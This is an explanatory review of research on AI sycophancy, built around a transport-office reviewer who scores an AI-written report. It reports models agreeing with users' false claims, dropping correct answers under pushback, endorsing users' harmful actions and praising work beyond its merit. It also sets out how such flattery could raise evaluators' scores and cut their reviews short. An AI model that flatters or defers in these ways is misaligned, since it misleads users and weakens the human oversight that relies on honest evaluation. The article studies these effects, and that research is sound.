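# How flattery and agreement from AI models affect the people who rate them

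## What counts as flattering an evaluator

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to agree with the views people state and to praise the work people show them. Researchers call this sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts or the merits of the work support. Developers rely heavily on people to judge AI systems by comparing answers, scoring them, and deciding whether a piece of AI work is good enough to use. If people give higher scores to replies because they are pleasant, those scores partly measure pleasantness.

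Suppose a city transport office has an AI system write a report on whether a new ticketing scheme reduced bus delays. The report compares the three months before the scheme with the three months after it and finds that delays fell by a fifth. A staff member must review the report, score it from 1 to 7, and then accept it or send it back. Halfway through her review, she types that the method looks sound to her. The system agrees and adds that she has read the report more carefully than most reviewers would.

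The reply doesn't change the report. Its first half repeats her opinion without giving a reason for it, yet it could make her surer of that opinion and stop her looking for faults. The second half is about her, and could make her like the system more, which might raise her score by a point. Suppose the three months before the scheme were winter and the three after were spring, so that snow could explain the whole difference. A reply that pointed this out would also change her score, but through something she can check in the report. So would a reply that agreed with her and directed her to an appendix with the same comparison for the previous year. A system can give flattering replies without being prompted to, and the baseline model in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) was already considerably sycophantic.

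### Agreement, praise and validation

Agreement means siding with a view or answer the person has stated. Praise means positive statements about the person, their abilities or their work, and flattery is praise they have not earned. Validation means telling a person that their feelings, actions or self-image are justified. The reviewer received agreement and praise. She would also have received validation if she had said she felt guilty about spending only half an hour on the report and the system had assured her that nobody could expect more.

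Agreement, praise and validation can each occur without the others. "Yes, the comparison is fair" agrees without praising anyone. "That is a sharp question, but the comparison is not fair" praises while disagreeing. "I understand why you feel that way", an example from *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), validates an emotion without judging the person's abilities or ideas. Cheng (2025) describes a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. The model answers that they did not, which validates the user while openly disagreeing with them. A test that counted only agreement would record that reply as disagreement and miss the validation.

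Agreement and praise are also separable inside the models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, recorded the internal activity of several models on simple arithmetic and factual questions. For each behaviour, they computed the average difference in activity between replies that showed it and replies that did not, then added that difference back in while the model was running. Increasing either agreement with false claims or praise had little effect on the other. Training a model out of one habit may therefore leave the other in place. Experimenters can also separate the two for human readers. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied compliments and changes of stance independently in a study of 224 people.

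Sycophancy can also be less overt, as when a system thanks the reviewer for her remark and moves on to the next chapter without mentioning the winter months. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that the term covers both overt behaviour and this sort of omission or softening. They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back averaged +2.13 and unwarranted praise +1.74. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings averaged only +0.39, and expressing excitement about the conversation −0.16. The researchers disagreed considerably about individual behaviours, although 94% called sycophancy a significant problem. Two experiments on "sycophancy" may therefore have exposed people to quite different behaviours.

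### Why correctness matters

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the term "sycophancy" only when affirming the user undermines accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. Politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and appropriate empathy do not qualify on their own. If the transport report had corrected for the season, for example, the reviewer would have been right about the method, and the system's "yes" would have been accurate.

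Sycophantic agreement is easy to distinguish from genuine agreement in arithmetic. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic, whereas if the user claims 6 and the model answers 6, it is genuine. In their 2025 study, Vennemeyer and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly without a hint, because otherwise they would have mistaken ignorance for deference.

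*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines inappropriate agreement as endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that should have been corrected or qualified. Its measuring tool, a language model, first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Both ratings are needed to judge whether agreement was inappropriate, and a reply that strongly challenges a valid claim counts as a separate fault. Without the first step, a system that disagreed with every user would appear free of sycophancy. On 299 replies that three of the researchers had labelled by hand, the tool matched the majority label 275 times.

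There is some dispute about what "correct" should mean here. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues for judging agreement by the evidence available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can turn out to be true. On that view, the system's "yes" could be sycophantic even if the method later proved sound, as long as only the reviewer's own remark supported it. This is probably the better test for oversight, because an endorsement without evidence is no safer when it happens to be right. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much the evidence supported.

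Praise needs a reference point as well. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2026) start from V, the quality of what the user contributed, and E, the quality one would expect from that user, both between 0 and 1. The praise that the situation warrants is

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Warranted praise thus grows as the user exceeds expectations, up to a ceiling that α sets. If P is the praise actually given, the excess is max(0, P − W). The researchers calculate this separately for praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), of the process ("You thought through this carefully") and of the result ("That's a strong argument"), and add up the three with different weights. They took the weights and the other constants from replies that two of them had marked as warranted or excessive. The same congratulations for solving 5 + 5 can then suit a child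 and be absurd for a mathematics professor.

Context improved the measure. When one reply was excessive and the other acceptable, the amount of praise alone ranked the pair correctly about 85% of the time, and the full formula did so about 92% of the time. Which replies count as excessive is still partly a matter of taste. When two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged which replies were excessive, their agreement was only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

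If a reviewer really has read a report with unusual care, complimenting her for it is deserved and isn't sycophantic. But the compliment has no bearing on the report's quality, and it could still raise her score.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Most of these measures look at the model's text. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that none of the measures it reviewed explicitly assessed how people perceive the behaviour. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) set out to measure those perceptions in conversations about personal and moral matters, where there is no answer key.

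The researchers used research papers and five online dictionaries to draw up 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour. A first sample of 291 people each read one conversation about a stressful situation and rated the chatbot on every statement. The researchers dropped statements about sincerity and naturalness because they gave erratic statistical results. They also temporarily dropped two about disagreement, because the chatbots hardly ever disagreed. Eight statements remained. The researchers put back eight others that they thought important in theory, including the two about disagreement, and gave the 16 to a second sample of 291. This time half of the chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and half to challenge the user's view.

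Factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, reduced the 16 statements to eight, in three groups. A third sample of 295 people, who read different conversations, brought the total to 877 people. A model with three factors, one for each group, fitted the third sample's ratings clearly better than a model with one, though one of the usual indices of fit fell just outside the acceptable range. The table lists the eight statements with their average scores from the second sample, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the statements, "A" is the human user.

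| Factor | Statements | Flattering chatbots | Challenging chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported A's viewpoint; disagreed with A's points (reversed); questioned A's assumptions (reversed) | 4.46 | 2.70 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery; appeared eager to please A; prioritized getting in A's good graces | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; appeared excited to engage with A | 3.93 | 3.51 |

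The excitement factor separates the two kinds of chatbot least, and the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues did not call excitement sycophantic. It still matters for ratings, because people trusted excited chatbots more and obsequious ones less.

The scale has two limits in a case like the reviewer's. Despite its name, the uncritical agreement factor has no item on whether the user was right, so a chatbot that agrees with a well-founded opinion scores high. The raters were also onlookers reading other people's conversations, whereas the reviewer is the one receiving the agreement. Rehani and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is less visible to the person receiving it, to whom agreement with a sensible view just looks sensible.

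### Users, appointed evaluators and what they decide

A user is someone who uses an AI for their own purposes and may also rate it. The 391 participants in one study in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) were users in this sense. Each described a situation in their own life on which they wanted advice, discussed it with either an affirming or a neutral AI, and then rated how much emotional and practical support the AI had given. If affirmation raised a rating of emotional support, it is hard to call that a mistake, because participants were rating how supported they felt, and nobody is better placed to judge that.

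An evaluator is anyone whose rating or verdict is used to judge an AI system or its work. Users become evaluators when a company counts their thumbs-up. An appointed evaluator, such as the reviewer at the transport office, is given the task of judging, and her own comfort is not part of what she assesses. She may also have training, a checklist or a colleague who reads the report after her. Any of these might weaken the effect of a compliment, but that needs to be tested. Most experiments on sycophancy have studied ordinary users, and results from people discussing their own relationships may not apply to someone checking a report on buses.

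These people also give different kinds of judgments. An approval rating is a score for how good, satisfying or trustworthy an AI or its answer seems to the person giving it. An oversight verdict is a decision with consequences, such as pass or fail, safe or unsafe, accept or send back. The reviewer gives both. A compliment might raise her score from 5 to 6 without changing her decision to accept the report. It might also leave her score unchanged but lead her to skip the extra ten minutes of review in which she would have noticed the winter months.

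### Flattery without a motive

People usually flatter each other for a purpose. Social psychologists call it ingratiation when someone tries to be liked by a person who has something to give, such as a boss. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) contrast this with AI sycophancy, which they trace to training data, training objectives and design choices. Ye and colleagues likewise treat AI sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and assume nothing about intent, which researchers can seldom observe.

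Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users in order to please them. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions together with a user's false claim about the answer. In one condition, the instructions told the model that the user would see its reply and might respond. In the other, they said that only a private grader would see it. If the models were trying to please the user, the false claim should have influenced them less when the user would not see the reply, but its influence stayed about the same. The models also followed false claims from apparently credible outside sources more often than they followed the user's. The experiment covered only factual agreement, so it does not show what drives praise, and it cannot rule out that some models sometimes flatter strategically. The effect on an evaluator does not depend on the motive, because the evaluator reads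 the same text either way.

Training may be part of the explanation. Most chatbots are trained using preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people chose. These people's roles differ across the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. Chatbot Arena holds votes from real users, HH-RLHF holds choices by crowdworkers who were instructed to imagine that they had written the request, and Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries.

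Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on preference data to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly. If the transport office's reviewer had chosen between the flattering reply and the one about the winter months, a standard preference record would contain both replies and her choice, but not whether the method was sound.

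## How often models agree with people and praise their work

Most tests of sycophancy ask a model the same question twice, once in neutral wording and once with a hint of what the user thinks or wants to hear. If the answers shift toward the hint over hundreds or thousands of questions, the hint is the likely cause, because the rest of the text is the same.

Ethan Perez and colleagues published an influential set of these tests in 2022, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published another in 2023. Researchers still use the tests, though the models of that time are long out of date. Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain, in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran both sets on GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, before having people chat with it and rate it. They tested the model without special instructions, and then with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic.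 Under the objective instructions, the model had to judge claims on their merits, point out faults in the user's reasoning, keep its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument, and stay respectful.

### The standard tests

In the opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, the user expresses a view and then asks a question with two possible answers. For example, a user might say that their field relies too heavily on ever larger models and then ask whether it does. The test measures how often the model picks the answer that fits the user's view. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. On the NLP Survey, a set of questions about language-technology research, GPT-5.4-mini without instructions matched the user's view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

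A model that ignored the user's view would still match it on about half of the questions, so the score of 71.7% is higher than the share of questions on which the model gave in to the user. If the model followed the user on a fraction f of the questions and ignored the user on the rest, it would match the user on f + (1 − f)/2 of them, which makes f about 43%. The same calculation gives about 10% for the objective version.

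In the challenge test from Sharma and colleagues, the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether it is sure, and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 4.2% for the objective version to 15.4% for the strongly sycophantic one. In a variant where the user suggests a wrong answer when first asking the question, the rates ranged from 3.0% to 9.7%.

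Longer arguments lowered accuracy more. Naveed and Fain also had a simulated user argue for a wrong answer over several turns, using questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. At the end, the model without instructions answered 59.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for the objective version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Some answers may have been wrong from the start, so these figures don't measure exactly how often the models gave in. All four versions were about equally knowledgeable, scoring between 53% and 55% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam in which the user expresses no view.

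The feedback test, also from Sharma and colleagues, is the closest of the three to reviewing a piece of work. The model comments on an argument, a mathematical solution or a poem, then comments on the same text after the user has said "I really like" it, "I wrote" it, or the opposite. GPT-4o compares the two sets of comments and picks the more positive one. Naveed and Fain ran every comparison twice with the order reversed, in case GPT-4o favoured the comments it read first, and left ties out of the percentages. Without instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's comments were more positive in 94.7% of the remaining pairs after "I really like" and in 79.5% after "I wrote". For the objective version, the figures were 65.2% and 64.4%.

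Naveed and Fain also tested whether the model would side with both people in a dispute. They used 1,591 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and presented each dispute once from each side. Without instructions, the model told both parties they were not at fault in about a quarter of the disputes. The table gives the results for three of the four versions. In the first five rows, 50% would mean the user's words had no effect on average.

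| Result | Objective | No instructions | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the user's view (NLP Survey) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Feedback more positive after "I really like" | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Feedback more positive after "I wrote" | 64.4% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Feedback more positive after "I did not write" | 48.0% | 45.6% | 37.6% |
| Feedback more positive after "I really dislike" | 7.1% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
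| Correct after repeated challenge (TruthfulQA) | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Clears both sides of the same quarrel | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |

The instruction to be objective helped much less when the user disliked the text. It brought the figure for "I really like" most of the way back to 50%, but the figure for "I really dislike" only rose from 2.2% to 7.1%. Even the objective version nearly always became more negative about a text the user disliked. A model can defer to a user by being too harsh, although people usually think of sycophancy as being too positive.

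The feedback figures show how often the comments became more positive, not by how much, so a single added compliment could decide a pair. The figures also come from one small model and depend on GPT-4o's judgment of tone.

### Compared with human advisers

People also agree with each other, and none of these tests shows whether models do it more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from a professional columnist or from Reddit. A language model then labelled each human and AI answer as explicitly endorsing what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly declining to endorse it, or taking no clear position. Of the human answers that took a clear position, 39% endorsed the user's action.

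The "49% more often than humans" in the article's abstract is best read as a difference of 49 percentage points. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the article's title lists the rate for every model, and the average is 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as the human advisers did. A relative increase of 49% would put their rate at only about 58%. The body of the published article also gives a difference of 48 points for these advice requests. Its chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes those differences as running from 38 to 55 percentage points.

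These rates leave out answers that took no clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of the models' answers, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. When those answers are included, using counts from the preprint, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 25% of answers on average and humans in about 12%. The models' rate is still about twice the human rate, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13, and the two least affirming models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, are about level with humans. The human answers also aren't typical of everyday advice. They were mainly the most popular replies on Reddit, which may be blunter than a friend's advice.

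Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average, and The Decoder gives a range from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The human rate was 0% because the researchers had picked only posts with that verdict. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The human reply explained that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

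The last of the three collections contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature. Models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. These statements had no human comparison.

The researchers ran all these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results are better evidence that the behavior was widespread then than of how common it is today.

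### Excessive praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues used their measure of excess praise to test how often four models give unearned compliments, which endorsement rates don't count. They found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The topic of a question affected how often models praised users excessively more than the choice of model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of its replies about chemistry and 1.3% of those about economics, but in 41.9% of those about moral reasoning. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A model's overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of topics in the test.

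In one example, a user presented as a therapist justified being a physician by saying little more than that being there seems better than walking away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called this "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". In another, a teacher offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and the model praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

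A plausible reason for the difference is that a chemistry answer is right or wrong, so praising a wrong one would be an obvious mistake. A compliment on someone's moral reasoning is harder to show wrong. Remarks about whether a report's method is sound probably fall in between. The transport office's reviewer could be wrong about the winter months, but she could also make a vague comment about the report's "balanced approach", which a model could call insightful without contradicting any fact.

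### The newest models

Results for models released since the middle of 2026 are mixed and depend on how the user pushes back. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 recent models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic introduced in its *System Card* of July 24, 2026. Each model first judged whether the behaviour in a short story was wrong or acceptable. The user then sent one line of pushback and asked for the verdict again. Because models sometimes change their answer simply when asked twice, Huang and Zhang repeated each conversation without the pushback and subtracted the rate of changed verdicts from the rate with pushback.

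Some of the lines stated the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, while others disputed the model's answer without offering another. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdict, in percentage points averaged over 240 stories.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
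| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, how easily a model yielded when a person stated an opinion was almost unrelated to how easily it yielded when a person disputed what it said. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. Claude Opus 5 hardly yielded in either case.

This makes it hard to say whether a new model is less sycophantic than the last one. Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. In Huang and Zhang's test, Sonnet 5 changed its answer less often than Sonnet 4.6 when the user merely disputed it, but changed its verdict far more often when the user stated an opinion. Both findings can be true if Anthropic's tests covered different behaviour.

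How often an opposing opinion changes a model's answer also depends on the model's own certainty, which averages don't show. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times without any pressure. On stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had always reached the same verdict, an opposing opinion made it change its answer 17.5 percentage points more often. On the ten stories where its verdicts were most divided, it did so 91.7 points more often. The other models that were swayed showed the same pattern, usually less strongly. An evaluator is most likely to want a second opinion on borderline cases, and if those are borderline for the model too, they are the cases where an opposing opinion is most likely to change its answer.

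Changing an answer under pressure isn't always a fault. The stories had no official right answers, but Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which did. When challenged, one model reworked the sum and corrected its mistakes, while another dropped correct answers without showing any new working. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish between the two.

The opposite fault is stubbornness. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models switched to an answer the user suggested on factual questions, where half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a source the researchers described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 still switched only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 switched 98% of the time. Instructing models to resist the user's opinions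 also made them less responsive to the trustworthy sources. A model that scores well on tests of sycophancy might therefore reject a correction from a reviewer who has found a real error in a report.

Both experiments looked only at changed answers, so they don't show whether the newest models have become more sparing with praise.

### What an evaluator gives away

The tests so far mostly put the user's opinion into the conversation. Many AI systems also store information about their users and insert it before each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the effect of this with SycoDrift, a collection of 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional user and designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before each one.

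The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Raising the stakes of the user's claim made no difference on average.

The researchers tried adding other kinds of text to find out why. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so simply including a profile wasn't enough. A long exchange about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so length wasn't the cause either. Long personal conversations raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user. The user's own profile had much less effect when the long technical exchange came between it and the message, with a total increase of only 2.42 points.

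A matching profile probably works by adding information that the message leaves out. It may include the user's values, job or loyalties, and so indicate which answer they would welcome. The size of the effect could be quite different in everyday use, however, because real profiles are often incomplete and most real messages aren't written to provoke agreement.

The user's phrasing was even more strongly associated with inappropriate agreement than the profile was. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2% for messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% for messages that showed a lot. "I just need you to confirm that the method is fine" would be an example of the first kind, and "Tell me if I have missed something" of the second.

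An evaluator can reveal her opinion in all of these ways. If the transport office's reviewer asks "The method is sound, isn't it?", her question closely resembles the opinion test. If she pastes in a draft verdict that says the report is ready to accept, she shows that she likes it. If the draft rejects the report, the system might criticise small faults that it would otherwise have left out. She may also reveal her leanings without writing anything. If the office's system has stored a note that she helped to design the ticketing scheme, even a neutral question about the bus delays could get an answer that favours the scheme.

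None of these experiments used appointed evaluators, and the feedback test did not ask a model to assess its own report. But if models behave the same way in those situations, an evaluator who asks one for a second opinion may partly get her own opinion back. Two reviewers with opposite leanings could ask the same system about the same winter months and each conclude that it had confirmed their view.

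## Why flattery and agreement work on the person who receives them

In his 1964 book *Ingratiation*, the social psychologist Edward E. Jones described flattery as one of several ways to make oneself liked, along with agreeing with someone's opinions and presenting oneself in a good light. A chatbot that praises or agrees with an evaluator uses much the same words as an ingratiating colleague would, whatever the cause.

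A reply that flatters or agrees with an evaluator could raise her rating in at least four ways. She might like the system more, want its compliment to be true, or feel that she owes it something. She might also take its agreement as evidence that she is right, and therefore that the system is good at its job. These explanations differ in which ratings they predict will rise and for whom, but few experiments clearly distinguish between them.

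### Liking the flatterer

People enjoy hearing good things about themselves and find it hard not to like someone who thinks highly of them. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) trace this idea to Jones in *Too Naïve to Lead*. An evaluator who likes a system may rate everything it does more generously. If flattery works through liking, it should raise scores for friendliness more than scores for accuracy, and it should have the least effect when the evaluator has a specific fact to check.

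Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled earlier research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an annotated bibliography on career success, lists his average effects from 69 studies as 0.31 for flattery, 0.23 for agreeing with the other person's opinions, and 0.05 for doing favours. These figures are in units of d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

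If the scores that reviewers give to similar reports have a standard deviation of one point on a scale from 1 to 7, an effect of 0.31 would add about a third of a point. A randomly chosen flattered reviewer would then give a higher score than a randomly chosen unflattered one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. These estimates may be too high for a score that is supposed to reflect quality. Cavazza and Guidetti note in *Captatio Benevolentiae* that Gordon found flattery improved ratings of competence much less than it improved liking.

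Interviewers and managers, whose task is to judge, tend to give somewhat higher ratings to people who flatter and agree with them. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled 18 articles on how candidates and employees try to influence their ratings. After correction for measurement error, tactics aimed at the rater, such as flattery, agreement and favours, correlated at 0.17 with interview ratings and 0.25 with job performance ratings. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Some of that may not be bias, because employees who get on well with their managers may also do better work.

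Accuracy affects liking too. In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* (1969), each participant received four assessments from people working for the experimenters, one for each combination of favourable or unfavourable and accurate or inaccurate. Participants liked the assessors more when the assessment was favourable, and also when it was accurate. A false compliment therefore still benefits from being favourable, but wins less liking than a true one. A vague compliment may avoid most of that loss because the recipient can't easily check it.

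In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether flattery from a computer works in the same way. Their 41 participants worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral comments. People in the flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably than people who received neutral comments. Sincere praise had similar effects.

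The experiment is too small to show how large the effect is. With about 14 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, more than three times Gordon's average for flattery. Later results were also less consistent. According to *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, Johnson and Gardner found that only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's. Lee found that flattery improved people's overall impressions of the computer and their ratings of its performance.

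### Protecting a good opinion of oneself

Most people already think well of themselves, so a compliment tends to fit what they believe. Rogers and colleagues argue that recipients often don't examine the flatterer's motives because rejecting the compliment would mean giving up something pleasant. A reviewer who decides that a system is a poor judge of reports also has less reason to believe what it said about her, so it is easier for her to believe the compliment if she rates the system highly.

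If this explanation is right, praise should affect its recipient more than an onlooker, and it should have the most effect on someone whose opinion of herself has just fallen. Roos Vonk's 2002 article on self-serving interpretations of flattery concerns the difference between recipients and onlookers. A compliment to somebody else doesn't raise an onlooker's self-esteem. As Cavazza and Guidetti summarise Vonk's account, onlookers are therefore more inclined to question the flatterer's sincerity, and they rate the flatterer less favourably than the recipient does.

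The interview studies show a similar difference. Peck and Levashina found that tactics aimed at the other person correlated with ratings at 0.21 when the interviewer gave the rating and at 0.09 when an observer did. These estimates come from only eight sets of data for interviewers and four for observers, and their plausible ranges overlap (0.09 to 0.33 for interviewers, 0.04 to 0.13 for observers). Vanity is one possible explanation for the difference. Peck and Levashina suggest another, which is that an interviewer who has to ask questions, listen and judge at the same time finds it harder to separate charm from the content of the answers.

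Cavazza and Guidetti found no such suspicion among onlookers in their own experiments. In the first, 63 Italian students read part of a speech by a fictitious candidate in a university election. In some versions, the candidate said he had always valued the students of the department he was addressing. That department was either the reader's own or philosophy. Readers rated him highest when he praised their own department and lowest when he praised nobody. His rating when he praised the philosophy students was in between and did not differ reliably from the other two.

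In the second experiment, the candidate spoke to university students or to farmers. The researchers recruited 175 students and excluded 41 who couldn't remember which audience he had addressed. Praise improved his ratings among onlookers as well as members of the praised group. Both experiments used a single compliment to a whole group, so they don't refute Vonk's account of personal flattery. But they suggest that a colleague reading a reviewer's conversation with an AI system might take the system's compliments as a sign that it is pleasant, and not necessarily as a warning.

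Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested the role of self-image more directly in experiments from 2010, in which they showed people a department store advertisement that praised its readers' sense of style. In one experiment, participants first wrote about either a part of their personality they wanted to change or a trait they valued. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, self-criticism made the flattery more effective and self-affirmation made it less effective. The advertisement's friendliness alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because both groups read the same compliments. The result suggests that a reviewer whose manager has just criticised her work would be easier to flatter than one who has just received good news.

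People also differ in how much they care whether praise is sincere. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received feedback from faces on a screen. They recognised the flattery and preferred a face that praised them sincerely, but they still liked the flattering face more than one in a control condition. The more a participant tended to seek praise, the less their liking for the sincere and flattering faces differed (a correlation of −0.42).

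### Returning a favour

Flattery can also make people feel obliged to return the favour. Rogers and colleagues describe recipients as reciprocating compliments with favourable treatment, and a high score is a very easy way to do that. If this explanation is right, practical help should raise ratings, as praise does, but only for the system that helped, not for another one just like it. For example, if the transport office's system had found a lost file for the reviewer in the morning, its report on bus delays might get a better score in the afternoon.

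Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return favours to machines. Each of their 76 participants searched for information on a computer, which gave either very useful or mediocre results. Participants could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human vision. Half did this on the computer they had just used and half on another, identical one.

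People who had received useful results made an average of 11.0 comparisons for the same computer and 5.9 for a different one. They also spent longer on the task for the same computer (104 seconds compared with 60) and got more of the comparisons right. People who had received mediocre results made more mistakes for the same computer than for a different one, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation.

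The second computer is a good control because both groups had received equally useful information. If that information had only put people in the mood to work, they should have worked equally hard on either machine. But they may have worked harder for the machine that helped them because they liked it, without feeling that they owed it anything. The experiment also measured work, not ratings. In Gordon's figures, doing favours had an effect of only 0.05, so returning a favour has the weakest support as an explanation for higher scores.

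### When the motive is plain

Flattery can backfire if the recipient sees what the flatterer wants. Cavazza and Guidetti cite several studies of selling in which compliments became less persuasive, or counterproductive, when customers suspected the salesperson of an ulterior motive. *Political Skills which Increase Income* reports that Gordon found ingratiation less effective when it was obvious, though it usually still had some effect.

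According to the same bibliography, Gordon found that ingratiation worked in laboratory experiments, but its average effect in real settings was negative. This may be because of how obvious the ingratiation was, since the difference between settings was no longer significant once Gordon took obviousness into account. A colleague who sees someone every day is probably better at spotting a change in their manner than a student who has just met them.

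More recent evidence doesn't show the same reversal. Peck and Levashina found that tactics aimed at the other person were slightly more strongly related to ratings in real interviews (0.20) than in mock ones (0.15). They also quote an earlier analysis by Higgins and colleagues in which ingratiation had a positive effect both in the laboratory and in the field, though the correlation was higher in the laboratory (0.33) than in the field (0.21). So we shouldn't assume that flattery stops working when a judgment has real consequences.

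Recognising flattery may not cancel its effect either. Most of Chan and Sengupta's participants recognised that the store was praising them to sell clothes. In one experiment, according to their university's summary (HKUST, 2010), some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the store and its leaflet, while others had as long as they liked. The hurried group gave much more favourable ratings. Chan and Sengupta concluded that a compliment quickly creates a positive feeling, which persists even after people have had time to think and correct for it.

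In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for a store that had flattered them and one for a store that hadn't. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. The positive feeling had apparently lasted better than the reasons for discounting it. The feeling also persisted after bad news about the store, such as high prices or a limited range of clothes, although people's considered opinions of the store became less favourable.

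This result would be awkward for anyone who collects ratings in a hurry or long after a conversation, but there is reason to be cautious about the numbers. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that one of the experiments had 55 students. If the coupon experiment was about that size, chance alone could have moved the 26-point gap by more than 20 points in either direction. A decision about a clothing coupon is also much less serious than a decision to accept a report.

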